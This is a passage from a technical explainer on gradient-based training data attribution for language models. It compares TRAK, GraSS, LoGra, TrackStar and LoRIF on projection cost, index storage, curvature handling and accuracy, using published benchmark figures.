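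3. Multiply each gradient by the random matrix. This gives a short vector φ of k numbers.
4. Correct for the covariance of the projected gradients and take the dot product, using the formula below.
5. Repeat all this for several models, each trained on a random half of the data, and average the results.

The score of training example i for a query z is

score(i) = φ(z)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

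Each row of Φ is one projected training gradient. The covariance matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the curvature in the influence formula. It has only k × k entries, or 16 million for k = 4,000 dimensions, which is small enough to invert directly. The last factor is small for an example that the model already predicts with confidence, because training on it changes the parameters very little.

Park and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that if gradient descent takes small steps and the gradients stay roughly fixed, the change in any output is a weighted sum of dot products between that output's gradient and the training gradients. A projection that preserves these dot products therefore roughly preserves the course of training.

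The TRAK paper also reports results with parts of the formula removed one at a time, using an image classifier that tells cats from dogs. The full formula had an LDS of 0.499. The LDS fell to 0.056 without the covariance correction and to 0.391 without the factor 1 − p.

Averaging over models matters just as much, since it reduces the noise from randomness in training. On the same task, the score rose from 0.096 with one model to about 0.5 with a hundred.

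Each extra model requires a training run and a gradient pass. Checkpoints from one run can partly replace separate models. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. A frontier developer usually has just one run, a case this test did not cover. Every checkpoint would also need its own gradient pass and stored gradients.

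### The 2023 experiments

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They compared TRAK with retraining on random subsets. Times are in minutes on one A100 GPU.

| Task | TRAK: models trained | Time | LDS | Retraining: models trained | Time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
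| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK was 125 to 275 times faster than retraining and somewhat more accurate. Retraining could become more accurate than TRAK, but only with even more models. An influence function that used the iterative solver LiSSA scored between 0.04 and 0.11. This baseline was weak because it covered only the last layer of each network. The comparison did not include EK-FAC.

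The largest language model in these experiments was mT5-small, with 300 million parameters. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on short encyclopedia passages and used TRAK to look for the passages from which it had learned each new fact. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, averaged over queries. TRAK scored 0.42, while BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, scored 0.77.

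Retraining reversed the order of the two methods. For 50 facts the model had learned, removing the passages that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%. Removing BM25's highest-ranked passages lowered it by 10%, and removing every passage marked as stating one of the facts lowered it by 12%. Evidently, the model does not learn a fact from every passage that states it, so a low MRR alone does not show that an attribution method has failed.

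### Memory and time for large models

A full random matrix soon becomes too large to store. It takes more than 1 TB for 300 million weights and 1,024 dimensions. Choe and colleagues estimate that it takes 128 TB for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 dimensions.

The multiplication also requires a lot of compute. It takes 2kn FLOPs per gradient, while computing the gradient takes about 6n FLOPs per token. For sequences of 512 tokens, projection therefore takes more compute than the gradient once k exceeds 1,536. It takes 2.7 times as much at k = 4,096 and 43 times as much at k = 65,536.

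Park and colleagues solved the memory problem by generating the random numbers as the processor needs them instead of storing them. Their code was more than 200 times faster than building the matrix one block at a time, but it still performs every multiplication. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) reports that on a V100, an older Nvidia processor, the code took 0.36 seconds per projection at 4,096 dimensions, 4 seconds at 65,536 and 15.5 seconds at 262,144.

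Park and colleagues had reported that their code could handle up to 80,000 dimensions with little increase in run time. Batching may explain part of the difference, since every gradient in a batch can reuse the same random numbers. Large models benefit less because the method needs each full gradient in memory before projecting it, and very few fit on a processor at once. Choe and colleagues conclude that, because of these limits, TRAK must use either small batches, which waste processor time, or few dimensions, which reduce accuracy.

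### A failed replication at full scale

Chang and colleagues used TRAK as a baseline for TrackStar, their own projection-based method. They first repeated the original fact-tracing test, in which each query has its correct sentences and 300 distractors. TRAK's MRR was 0.401, close to the original 0.42. When they then searched all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset with an 8-billion-parameter model, TRAK's MRR fell to 0.001.

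Some decline is inevitable with 65,000 times as many candidates. A method that ranks a correct sentence above 99% of the others would place it around fourth among 300 distractors, but around 196,000th in the full set. However, BM25 still scored 0.592 on the full set and TrackStar 0.365. TRAK also did poorly on influence, with a tail-patch score of −0.02 percentage points, compared with +0.90 for TrackStar.

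Chang and colleagues attribute most of the failure to two details. TRAK applies the factor 1 − p once per example, using the average probability of its tokens. Applying it to each token separately raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122.

The gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) is the gradient of log p divided by 1 − p. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient becomes 100 times larger, even though the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Multiplying each token's gradient by its own 1 − p cancels the increase exactly. Multiplying by the average of 1 − p over the passage does not, so the most predictable tokens can dominate the score. The problem does not arise in the image experiments because a classifier makes only one prediction per example.

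TRAK also does not scale gradients to the same length, so examples with unusually large gradients rank highly for many unrelated queries. In a separate test with plain dot products, scaling every gradient to length 1 raised the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266.

Random projection causes neither problem. TrackStar also uses it, with 65,536 dimensions. The replication is evidence against TRAK's scoring formula for long text, and a reason for caution about tests with only a few hundred candidates.

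### How many dimensions TRAK needs

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how large k must be for TRAK to separate influential training examples from irrelevant ones. They compared two extremes, a query identical to a training example and a query independent of all the training data.

With the covariance correction, reducing the dimension affects scores differently than it does for plain dot products. After the correction, a projected gradient has k components of roughly equal size. When the query matches the training example, the products of their corresponding components are all positive, so the score grows in proportion to k. When the two are unrelated, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the score grows only as √k. Reducing the dimension from n to k therefore shrinks the scores of influential examples to k/n of their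 original size, but those of unrelated examples only to √(k/n).

Without projection, an influential score exceeds an unrelated one by a factor of about ‖β‖, the length of the vector of true parameters that generated the data. Projection reduces this factor to ‖β‖ · √(k/n). It stays well above 1 only if

k ≫ n / ‖β‖²

The proof assumes that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, that extreme values in the data are rare, that the model is smooth, and that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere). Linear models and networks with one hidden layer can meet the conditions on the model. Chang and colleagues' model had 8 billion parameters but only 365 million training passages, so the proof does not cover it.

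The condition's threshold is also hard to calculate, because it depends on ‖β‖, which Tong and colleagues do not estimate for a language model. For eight billion parameters, the threshold is 800,000 dimensions if ‖β‖ is 100, and 8,000 if it is 1,000. Chang and colleagues found that results for their largest model were still improving at 65,536 dimensions, which suggests that smaller projections lose useful information.

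Tong and colleagues checked the theory on a simulated classification problem with 200 parameters. The table compares the 5th percentile of the influential scores with the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores. If the ratio of the first to the second is below 1, the two groups overlap.

| Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out retraining | 1.66 |
| Linearized model | 1.49 |
| Linearized model with the fast leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
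| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

The fast leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Linearizing the model can change a score by as much as the score itself, but it mostly keeps large scores above small ones. TRAK can therefore find strongly influential examples if the projection dimension k is large enough, but its exact ranking is unreliable.

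### Cheaper projections

Replacing the matrix of independent random numbers with a structured one can reduce the compute and memory that projection needs. Schioppa developed several such projections, including AFFD and QK. AFFD flips the signs of random entries in the gradient and mixes all n entries with a Hadamard transform, which needs only additions and subtractions. It then multiplies each entry by a random number, mixes again and keeps the first k results. The number of operations grows as n · log n, regardless of k. QK multiplies the gradient by a large matrix built from a few small random ones, so the large matrix never has to be stored in memory.

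The table gives the time for one projection on a V100 and the number of dimensions at which projected dot products reached a correlation of 0.95 or 0.99 with those of the full gradients.

| Method | Time, 4,096 dimensions | Time, 262,144 dimensions | Dimensions for 0.95 | Dimensions for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's projection code | 359 ms | 15,500 ms | – | – |
| AFFD | 213 ms | 209 ms | 1,024 | 8,192 |
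| QK | 84 ms | 90 ms | 16,384 | 131,072 |

QK is faster, but it needs 16 times as many dimensions, and therefore 16 times the disk space, to match AFFD's accuracy. AFFD is probably the better choice for a stored index, since the extra eighth of a second per gradient is spent only once. These correlations are for plain dot products without a curvature correction. Schioppa did not compute the LDS, which would have required fine-tuning at least 50 models.

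Schioppa also tested a simpler shortcut, keeping the gradient of only one layer. In GPT-2, dot products between the best layer's gradients had a correlation of 0.90 with those between full gradients. For the token embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, the correlation was only 0.16.

Hu and colleagues reduce the arithmetic further with a sparse projection. It adds each entry of the gradient, with a random sign, to one of the k outputs, so the work does not grow with k. It can also skip entries that are zero, which are common in the gradient of a single example. Their method, GraSS, first keeps a small random selection of the gradient's entries, then applies the sparse projection to them.

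They tested these options inside TRAK at 8,192 dimensions, on a small image classifier (ResNet-9) and on Music Transformer, which generates music. Each cell gives the LDS and the total projection time. The baseline is the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, an older structured projection.

| Projection | ResNet-9 | Music Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform | 0.475 in 82 s | 0.401 in 270 s |
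| Sparse projection | 0.475 in 17 s | 0.386 in 21 s |
| GraSS | 0.455 in 0.4 s | 0.341 in 2.7 s |
| Random selection only | 0.424 in 0.13 s | 0.147 in 0.5 s |

GraSS is 100 to 200 times faster than the baseline but loses 4% of the LDS on the first model and 15% on the second. Random selection alone works surprisingly well for the image classifier but fails for Music Transformer. Hu and colleagues can't yet explain why it works as well as it does, so predicting which models it suits is difficult.

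GraSS still starts from a full gradient, which is a problem for large models. The FactGraSS variant avoids this by selecting random entries from each layer's inputs and output gradients. It multiplies these to form a small piece of the layer's gradient, then applies the sparse projection. On GPT-2 small, with 4,096 dimensions per layer, FactGraSS scored 0.236 on the LDS and took 6.3 seconds. LoGra, which projects the inputs and output gradients with two small dense matrices, scored 0.234 and took 22.2 seconds.

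On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, FactGraSS compressed 73,800 tokens a second on one H200 GPU, compared with 26,900 for LoGra. The whole job of computing, compressing and saving the gradients sped up much less, from 7,400 tokens a second with LoGra to 8,700 with FactGraSS, so a billion tokens would take 32 hours instead of 38. Compression accounts for only about 12% of the time with FactGraSS, so eliminating it would raise the speed by only another 13%.

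## LoGra and TrackStar: recording small gradients in one pass

TRAK and GraSS compute a full gradient, with one number per parameter, before compressing it. LoGra (low-rank gradient projection), which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes a few thousand numbers per layer without forming the full gradient. It does this in a single pass over the text and saves the numbers to disk. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar, which has an equivalent projection, to index the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model.

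### Projecting the two factors

A layer's gradient is a table of products of inputs and output gradients, added up over the example's tokens:

∇W = Σₜ gₜ · aₜᵀ

Here aₜ is the list of inputs at token t and gₜ is the list of output gradients. Ordinary projection builds this table and multiplies it by a large random matrix. LoGra uses two small random matrices, P_i for the inputs and P_o for the output gradients, and applies them before the factors meet:

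P_o · ∇W · P_iᵀ = Σₜ (P_o · gₜ) · (P_i · aₜ)ᵀ

The two sides are equal, so we can compute the projected gradient from the right-hand side without forming the full gradient. For example, if a layer's inputs are (1, 2, −1) and its output gradients are (2, 1), the full gradient is a table with rows (2, 4, −2) and (1, 2, −1). With random signs (+, −, +) for the inputs and (+, −) for the outputs, the inputs reduce to 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 and the output gradients to 2 − 1 = 1, and their product is −2. Projecting the full table gives the same result. Each entry's sign is the product of its input sign and its output sign, and the signed sum is 2 − 4 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 = −2.

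The idea is older than LoGra. Chang and colleagues credit it to Pruthi and colleagues, who described it in 2020 as part of TracIn, an early gradient-based attribution method.

For a layer with n weights and k numbers kept, ordinary projection takes kn multiplications per example. If the layer has √n inputs and √n outputs, and each side keeps √k numbers, the two small projections take √(nk) multiplications each. Choe and colleagues therefore describe the computation as falling from order nk to order √(nk). This comparison leaves out the length of the text, which matters because the small projections run once per token and the large one only once per example.

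Two-sided projection still takes far less computation than ordinary projection. Each of the big MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B connects 4,096 units to 14,336 and has 59 million weights. Ordinary projection takes about 240 billion multiplications to reduce its gradient to 4,096 numbers. For a sequence of 512 tokens, two-sided projection with 64 numbers per side takes about 600 million, or 400 times fewer.

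The random matrices shrink even more. A full projection matrix takes 128 TB. The two-sided version needs 64 × (4,096 + 14,336), or 1.2 million, numbers for each MLP matrix, which comes to about 0.45 GB for all 96 at four bytes per number. Choe and colleagues put the total at about 1 GB.

Two-sided projection can be less precise than projection with 4,096 independent rows. For single tokens, the cosine between two gradients is the cosine between their inputs times the cosine between their output gradients. With 64 rows on each side, the estimate of each cosine has a typical error of 1/√64, or 0.125. If both true cosines are close to zero, the errors multiply to 0.016, the same as with 4,096 independent rows. But if the inputs are almost identical and the output gradients are unrelated, the error stays near 0.125, eight times as large. Adding up scores over many layers, each with its own random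 matrices, averages out some of this error.

### Add-on layers and LogIX

Choe and colleagues implement LoGra by adding a small side path of three matrices next to each layer. The first, P_i, reduces the layer's inputs to 64 numbers. The second is a 64 × 64 bottleneck filled with zeros, and the third, the transpose of P_o, expands the result to the layer's output width. Because the bottleneck is zero, the side path doesn't change the layer's output. The bottleneck's gradient is exactly the projected gradient, so any deep-learning framework can compute it with standard automatic differentiation.

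LoGra's side path has the same shape as the one in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), but LoGra doesn't train anything. LoRA is a widely used fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains two thin matrices beside each layer.

The same pass also provides the curvature. For each layer, the software averages the products of every pair of numbers in the projected gradients, giving a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that is small enough to invert directly. Unlike EK-FAC, this method does not assume that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. But it uses the real next tokens instead of tokens drawn from the model's predictions, so the result differs somewhat from the Gauss-Newton curvature.

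Choe and colleagues also tried a version in which P_i and P_o keep the directions of highest curvature, as estimated by K-FAC. This version beat random matrices on two image tasks but did worse on GPT-2. They suspect that their K-FAC code, written for networks that do not reuse weights across tokens, picked the wrong directions. They used random matrices for larger language models.

LogIX, the software package that implements LoGra, attaches to existing training code through hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls whenever a layer runs. A user adds a few lines around the training loop. LogIX saves one batch of gradients while the processor works on the next, and it reads them back in sequence, which is faster than random access.

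Sources disagree on whether LogIX supports FSDP, a PyTorch feature that splits a model's parameters across processors so that the model can be too large for any one of them. The logix-project software page lists FSDP as supported, but Liu and colleagues, who compared attribution libraries in 2026, report that LogIX can run copies of a model in parallel but does not support FSDP. With the same 64 × 64 projection and the same batch size, their own library, dattri-LLM, was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX in curvature-based attribution on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method can therefore run faster than Choe and colleagues measured.

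### The compute in a recording pass

Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, in three steps of 2 each. LoGra does not need the last step, which computes the weight gradients, because it works directly from the inputs and output gradients. If the original weights are frozen, the framework skips their gradients, and a recording pass takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter per token.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) makes a similar count for LoRA. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, each of the three steps takes N² multiply-adds, for a total of 3N². LoRA drops the third step and adds two thin matrices of width R, which brings the total to 2N² + 6NR, slightly more than two thirds of the original.

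For a Llama MLP matrix, LoGra's projections add about 1% to the FLOPs of the forward and backward steps, or 2% if the software runs the whole side path, including the part that only produces zeros.

The measured speed fits an estimate of 4 FLOPs per parameter per token. Choe and colleagues processed 4,696 tokens a second with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100. At 4 FLOPs, that is 150 trillion FLOPs a second, or 48% of the A100's half-precision peak. At 6, it would be 225 trillion, or 72%, which is implausibly high for a job that also writes to disk.

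The FLOP count is a less reliable guide to time. Hu and colleagues measured LoGra at 7,400 tokens a second on an H200, a newer processor, which is only about a quarter of that chip's peak. Their separate timing of the compression step implies that projection took about 27% of the total time. That is far more than its share of the FLOPs, because small matrix multiplications leave much of a large processor idle.

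### One billion tokens with Llama 3 8B

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra at scale with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and one billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They kept 64 numbers per side. The table gives speeds and memory use on one A100. Each pair in the table is one training sequence and one query.

| Stage | Batch | Speed | Processor memory |
|---|---|---|---|
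| LoGra, recording | 1 sequence | 3,430 tokens/s | 23 GB |
| LoGra, recording | 16 sequences | 4,696 tokens/s | 79 GB |
| LoGra, scoring | 4 queries | 1,600 pairs/s | 14 GB |
| LoGra, scoring | 256 queries | 79,004 pairs/s | 15 GB |
| EK-FAC, scoring | 4 queries | 12.2 pairs/s | 75 GB |

At the faster recording speed, recording a billion tokens takes 59 hours and costs about $240 at $4 an hour. If the sequences are 512 tokens long, scoring them all against 256 queries takes under two hours and costs $7.

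LoGra's top scoring speed is about 6,500 times that of EK-FAC. With four queries at a time, as in the EK-FAC run, LoGra is 131 times as fast, and larger query batches account for the remaining factor of about 50. Increasing the batch from 4 queries to 256 slowed LoGra's progress through the stored sequences by only 23%, because loading them takes most of the time and each load is used for every query in the batch.

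The comparison also leaves out the recording pass. With that pass included, LoGra takes 61 hours for the first 256 queries, compared with 11,300 for EK-FAC as Choe and colleagues ran it. If EK-FAC's queries shared one pass over the data, as in Grosse and colleagues' work, that pass would take at least 177 hours. LoGra would then be about three times as fast for the first batch and a hundred times as fast for each later batch.

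### Where the 3.5 TB comes from

The index for the billion tokens takes up 3.5 TB. The example code that Choe and colleagues published records only the three MLP matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. At 4,096 numbers per matrix, that makes 393,216 numbers per sequence, or 1.6 MB at four bytes each. A billion tokens make 1.95 million sequences of 512 tokens, which would take up 3.1 TB, or 3.5 TB if the sequences averaged 450 tokens. Recording the four attention matrices in each layer as well, but at two bytes per number, would give 3.6 TB with 512-token sequences. Choe and colleagues do not give the sequence length for this experiment, so both explanations are possible.

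For a 512-token sequence, the index holds roughly 1.8 MB, about 9,000 times less than the 16 GB of a raw gradient. Storing the projected factors separately, without multiplying them, no longer saves space. For 512 tokens, they contain 512 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per matrix, 16 times as many as their product.

Choe and colleagues write that storage, not compute, limited them to a billion tokens, and that with a petabyte of disk they could have processed more than 100 billion on the same hardware. For 100 billion tokens, they would have needed 350 TB of storage and, at their measured speed, about 5,900 A100-hours, or two months on their four A100s.

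At the quoted storage price, storing the 3.5 TB index for three months costs as much as recording it did.

Keeping more numbers per layer takes almost no extra compute, but the disk space grows in proportion. Hu and colleagues measured this with LoGra on GPT-2 small, using the LDS as the measure of accuracy:

| Numbers kept per layer | LDS | Projection time |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.119 | 20.5 s |
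| 1,024 | 0.182 | 21.0 s |
| 4,096 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |

Using sixteen times the storage roughly doubles the LDS, which shows little sign of levelling off. Recording on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model ran at about 7,300 tokens a second with 256 numbers per layer and 7,400 with 4,096.

The curvature matrix sets a second limit. With 256 numbers per side, each layer would have 65,536 numbers and a covariance matrix with 4.3 billion entries, which would take up 17 GB at four bytes per entry. Hu and colleagues consider such a matrix difficult even to store, let alone invert.

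### Accuracy and failures

Choe and colleagues compared attribution methods on models small enough to retrain, two image classifiers and GPT-2, using up to 1,800 retraining runs. In one test they removed each method's top-ranked examples, retrained, and checked how much the output changed, and in the other they computed the LDS. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than TRAK, plain gradient dot products and representation similarity, although TRAK was not part of the GPT-2 comparison. LoGra kept 128 numbers per side in these tests, which gives four times as many numbers per layer as in the Llama index, so the Llama scores are probably less accurate.

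For Llama 3 8B, the evidence consists of reading the top-ranked passages. When the model answered a question about how machine learning differs from deep learning, these passages explained the same subject, but for a tweet it wrote about environmental damage, the top passage advertised a safe-driving contest in Seattle.

Attribution failed more often for Pythia-1.4B, a smaller and weaker model. For its answer to a question about household robots, the top passage was a report on a criminal sentencing. When its text about American health care ended in a long, meaningless web address, two of the top three results were blocks of web-page code full of image addresses.

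Choe and colleagues offer three explanations:

- An incoherent output may have a gradient that carries little useful information, which would fit Pythia's higher failure rate.
- The sample may contain nothing relevant. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times as many as they searched, and they could only assume that its training data included most of OpenWebText.
- Gradients may reflect features that people do not notice, so a passage that looks irrelevant could have had a real effect.

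The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody retrained the model without the passages. The third explanation would also be hard to disprove by reading the results, because it can account for any odd match.

Very large gradients are a more clearly identified problem, as they were for TRAK. A sequence's gradient is a sum over tokens, so a few unusual tokens can dominate it. Choe and colleagues reduced the effect by dividing each score by a measure of the training example's influence on itself. Hu and colleagues saw error messages, character codes and repeated words near the top of their results. They filtered these out and presented the most relevant of the top ten passages, so their examples show that the method can find relevant passages but don't measure how often it does.

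### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues removed one source of doubt by searching everything the model had learned from. They had trained their 8-billion-parameter model on two passes over C4's 160 billion tokens, and they compared every passage with every query. TrackStar turns the gradient of a passage or query into a short vector:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

The steps are:

1. Compute the loss gradient ∇L for all parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.
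2. Divide each entry by the square root of V, the average squared gradient for that parameter. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates, already keeps this average. The division stops parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
3. Project the result with P. The model's 32 layers form eight blocks of four, with attention and MLP matrices kept apart, and two-sided projection reduces each of the 16 groups to 64 × 64 numbers. This makes 65,536 in total.
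4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature. Applying half of the correction to each side lets the score be a simple dot product.
5. Scale the vector to length 1, so that the score is a cosine.

The curvature matrix R is a mixture of one computed from training passages and one computed from the queries:

R = λ · R_queries + (1 − λ) · R_training

The queries in this experiment followed templates such as "[name] was born in the city of:". With the training curvature alone, many top passages simply resembled the template. Adding the query curvature reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share. Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 for C4, which reduced the weight of roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

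They tested the corrections separately by searching the 19.6 million encyclopedia sentences they also used to test TRAK. Tail-patch scores are in percentage points, and every version in the table scales vectors to length 1.

| Corrections | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | +0.65 |
| Optimizer | 0.300 | +0.71 |
| Training curvature | 0.290 | +0.85 |
| Optimizer and training curvature | 0.295 | +0.87 |
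| Optimizer and mixed curvature (TrackStar) | 0.365 | +0.90 |

The third row corresponds to LoGra's scoring formula. Adding the optimizer correction to it changes almost nothing, but can raise the compute from 4 to 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, because dividing a gradient entry by entry normally requires the full gradient. Adafactor, the optimizer in this experiment, approximates V with one number per row and one per column of each weight matrix, so software could scale the gradient's two factors instead. Adam, a more common choice, keeps a separate average for every parameter and does not allow this shortcut. A developer who uses Adam could probably leave out the correction and lose little, although Chang and colleagues did not test the mixed curvature without it.

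Scaling gradients to length 1 made the largest difference on the full C4 corpus. Across 5,415 factual queries, dot products with only the optimizer correction had an MRR of 0.003 and a tail-patch score of +0.04, mostly because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients. Scaling raised these figures to 0.252 and +1.95, and adding the mixed curvature raised them to 0.338 and +2.11. Keyword search was still better at ranking passages that state the fact, but its results affected the model less.

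For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated or implied the fact. A language model made these judgements, and a manual check found errors in 13% of its positive judgements and 11% of its negative ones. Other top passages gave partial support. For example, the first result for a Dutch writer's native language said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Some were clearly unrelated to the fact, such as the first result for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an announcement for a comics podcast.

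The results contained fewer relevant passages for the most frequent facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns these facts early, so the passages it learned them from have very small gradients by the final checkpoint. A larger index would not fix this, because the gradients lack the information.

### The size and cost of the C4 index

The index stores 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, which takes up 96 TB at four bytes per number. Chang and colleagues give the size as 87 TB, which agrees if they count a terabyte as 2⁴⁰ bytes, as many computer systems do.

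TrackStar's index takes about 600 bytes per token of text, compared with 3,500 for the LoGra index of Llama 3 8B. TrackStar saves space by projecting four layers together. An index of C4 with LoGra's layout would take about 560 TB.

Chang and colleagues do not report the compute for building the index. At 4 to 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, one pass over C4 takes between 5.1 × 10²¹ and 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a third to a half of the compute used to train the model. On A100s at half their peak speed, that would take 9,500 to 14,200 processor-hours and cost $38,000 to $57,000. Storing 96 TB at Choe and colleagues' price would cost another $25,000 a year.

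The mixed curvature adds some work for each new kind of query because it changes the lengths of all the stored vectors, and the software has to read the whole index again to rescale them. For tasks such as arithmetic and story writing, Chang and colleagues used the training curvature alone, which avoids the rescaling but was less accurate in the test on encyclopedia sentences.

Memory also limited the projection dimension. Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per passage, although results were still improving, because doubling the dimension would have doubled the index's size and search time.

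## Shrinking the stored index and reading it faster

Once a gradient index exists, most of the time for a query goes into reading it. In Li and colleagues' test of LoGra on GPT-2 small, loading took 96% of the 211 seconds. The disk delivered about 3 GB a second and the processor was mostly idle, so a faster processor would barely help. Speeding up queries therefore requires a smaller index or a search that reads less of it.

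Keeping fewer numbers per gradient makes the index smaller but lowers accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a setting f divides every layer's input and output widths, so halving f keeps four times as many numbers. The table shows LoGra on GPT-2 small with 233,000 training sequences. The curvature column gives the size of the matrix for one of the model's largest layers (768 by 3,072) at four bytes per number.

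| f | Numbers kept for that layer | Index | Curvature matrix | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,304 | 36 GiB | 21 MB | 0.137 |
| 16 | 9,216 | 144 GiB | 340 MB | 0.214 |
| 8 | 36,864 | 575 GiB | 5.4 GB | 0.312 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 2,298 GiB | 87 GB | – |

Accuracy is still rising at f = 8. The index grows in proportion to the number of values kept, and the curvature matrix grows with the square of that number, so at f = 4 a dense curvature matrix no longer fits in memory.

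Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, explain why the scores need so many dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is not enough because projection changes the curvature matrix before the software inverts it. Without damping, the projection needs at least one dimension for every direction that is not perfectly flat, which in a large model means roughly one per training example. With damping, the requirement follows the effective dimension instead:

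d(λ) = Σⱼ cⱼ / (cⱼ + λ)

Here cⱼ is the curvature in direction j, and each term is the fraction of that direction that remains after damping. If 1,000 directions have curvature 10λ and a million have curvature 0.001λ, the two groups contribute about 909 and 999, so the effective dimension is about 1,900 instead of 1,001,000. The number of dimensions must grow in proportion to d(λ)/ε², where ε sets the permitted error. That error is relative to how strongly each of the two gradients would influence itself without damping, which can be far more than the score between them, so the error can still hide a weak influence.

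### Two thin factors per gradient

Li and colleagues' own method, LoRIF (low-rank influence functions), keeps the large projection and compresses its result. After LoGra's two-sided projection, one example's gradient for one layer is a table with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. LoRIF approximates it as a column times a row:

G̃ ≈ u · vᵀ

LoRIF stores only u and v, which takes d₁ + d₂ numbers instead of d₁ × d₂. This is exact for a single token, but a whole sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so one pair of factors usually captures only part of it. LoRIF finds the best pair by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the table and its transpose until the vector settles on the dominant direction. Eight rounds are enough. Storing c pairs gives a rank-c approximation and takes c times the space.

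The largest matrices in OLMo-3-7B are 4,096 by 11,008. At f = 128, LoGra reduces the gradient of such a matrix to 32 × 86 = 2,752 numbers and stores them all. At f = 16, LoRIF reduces it to 256 × 688 = 176,128 numbers but stores only two factors, which take 256 + 688 = 944 numbers. LoRIF therefore keeps 64 times as many dimensions as LoGra in about a third of the storage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a later study of fine-tuning data that makes models less safe, uses the same factorization to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

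A single pair loses a lot of information. Li and colleagues measured how much of the squared size of 1,000 projected gradients each approximation retains:

| Model | Layers | One pair | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | attention | 38% | 68% |
| GPT-2 small | MLP | 30% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | attention | 39% | 64% |
| OLMo-3-7B | MLP | 31% | 51% |
| Apertus-70B | attention | 74% | 94% |
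| Apertus-70B | MLP | 55% | 77% |

Apertus-70B is an open model with 70 billion parameters. Its gradients compress much better, but Li and colleagues do not attribute this to size alone, because the architecture and data also differ.

Discarding two thirds of each gradient can still be worthwhile, because the space saved can hold more dimensions. On GPT-2 small at f = 16, storing single pairs instead of full tables lowers the LDS from 0.208 to 0.139 and shrinks the index from 144 GiB to 4.1 GiB. LoGra needs 36 GiB for the same accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore recommend making the projection as large as possible before adding pairs.

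### Curvature without a dense matrix

The factors shrink the index but not the curvature matrix. For that, LoRIF treats the projected gradients of all training examples as the rows of one large matrix and computes its truncated singular value decomposition. This finds the r directions v₁, …, vᵣ along which the gradients are largest overall, and the total squared size σᵢ² along each. The curvature is then approximately V · Σ² · Vᵀ + λI, where V holds the directions and Σ the values σᵢ. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, gives the inverse without building the matrix:

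(V · Σ² · Vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · I − (1/λ²) · V · (Σ⁻² + I/λ)⁻¹ · Vᵀ

Putting this between a query gradient q and a training gradient t gives

score = (1/λ) · [ q · t − Σᵢ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) · (vᵢ · q)(vᵢ · t) ]

The first term is the plain dot product. With single pairs it equals (u_q · u_t)(v_q · v_t), so the software can compute it without rebuilding the full table. The sum then subtracts most of the sharpest directions' contribution. With λ = 1, a retained direction with σ² = 9 keeps a tenth of its contribution, exactly as in the full inverse. A direction outside the top r with σ² = 0.1 keeps all of its contribution, whereas the full inverse would keep 91%. Flat directions stay in the score, which matters because Wang and colleagues found that discarding them lowered accuracy on image data.

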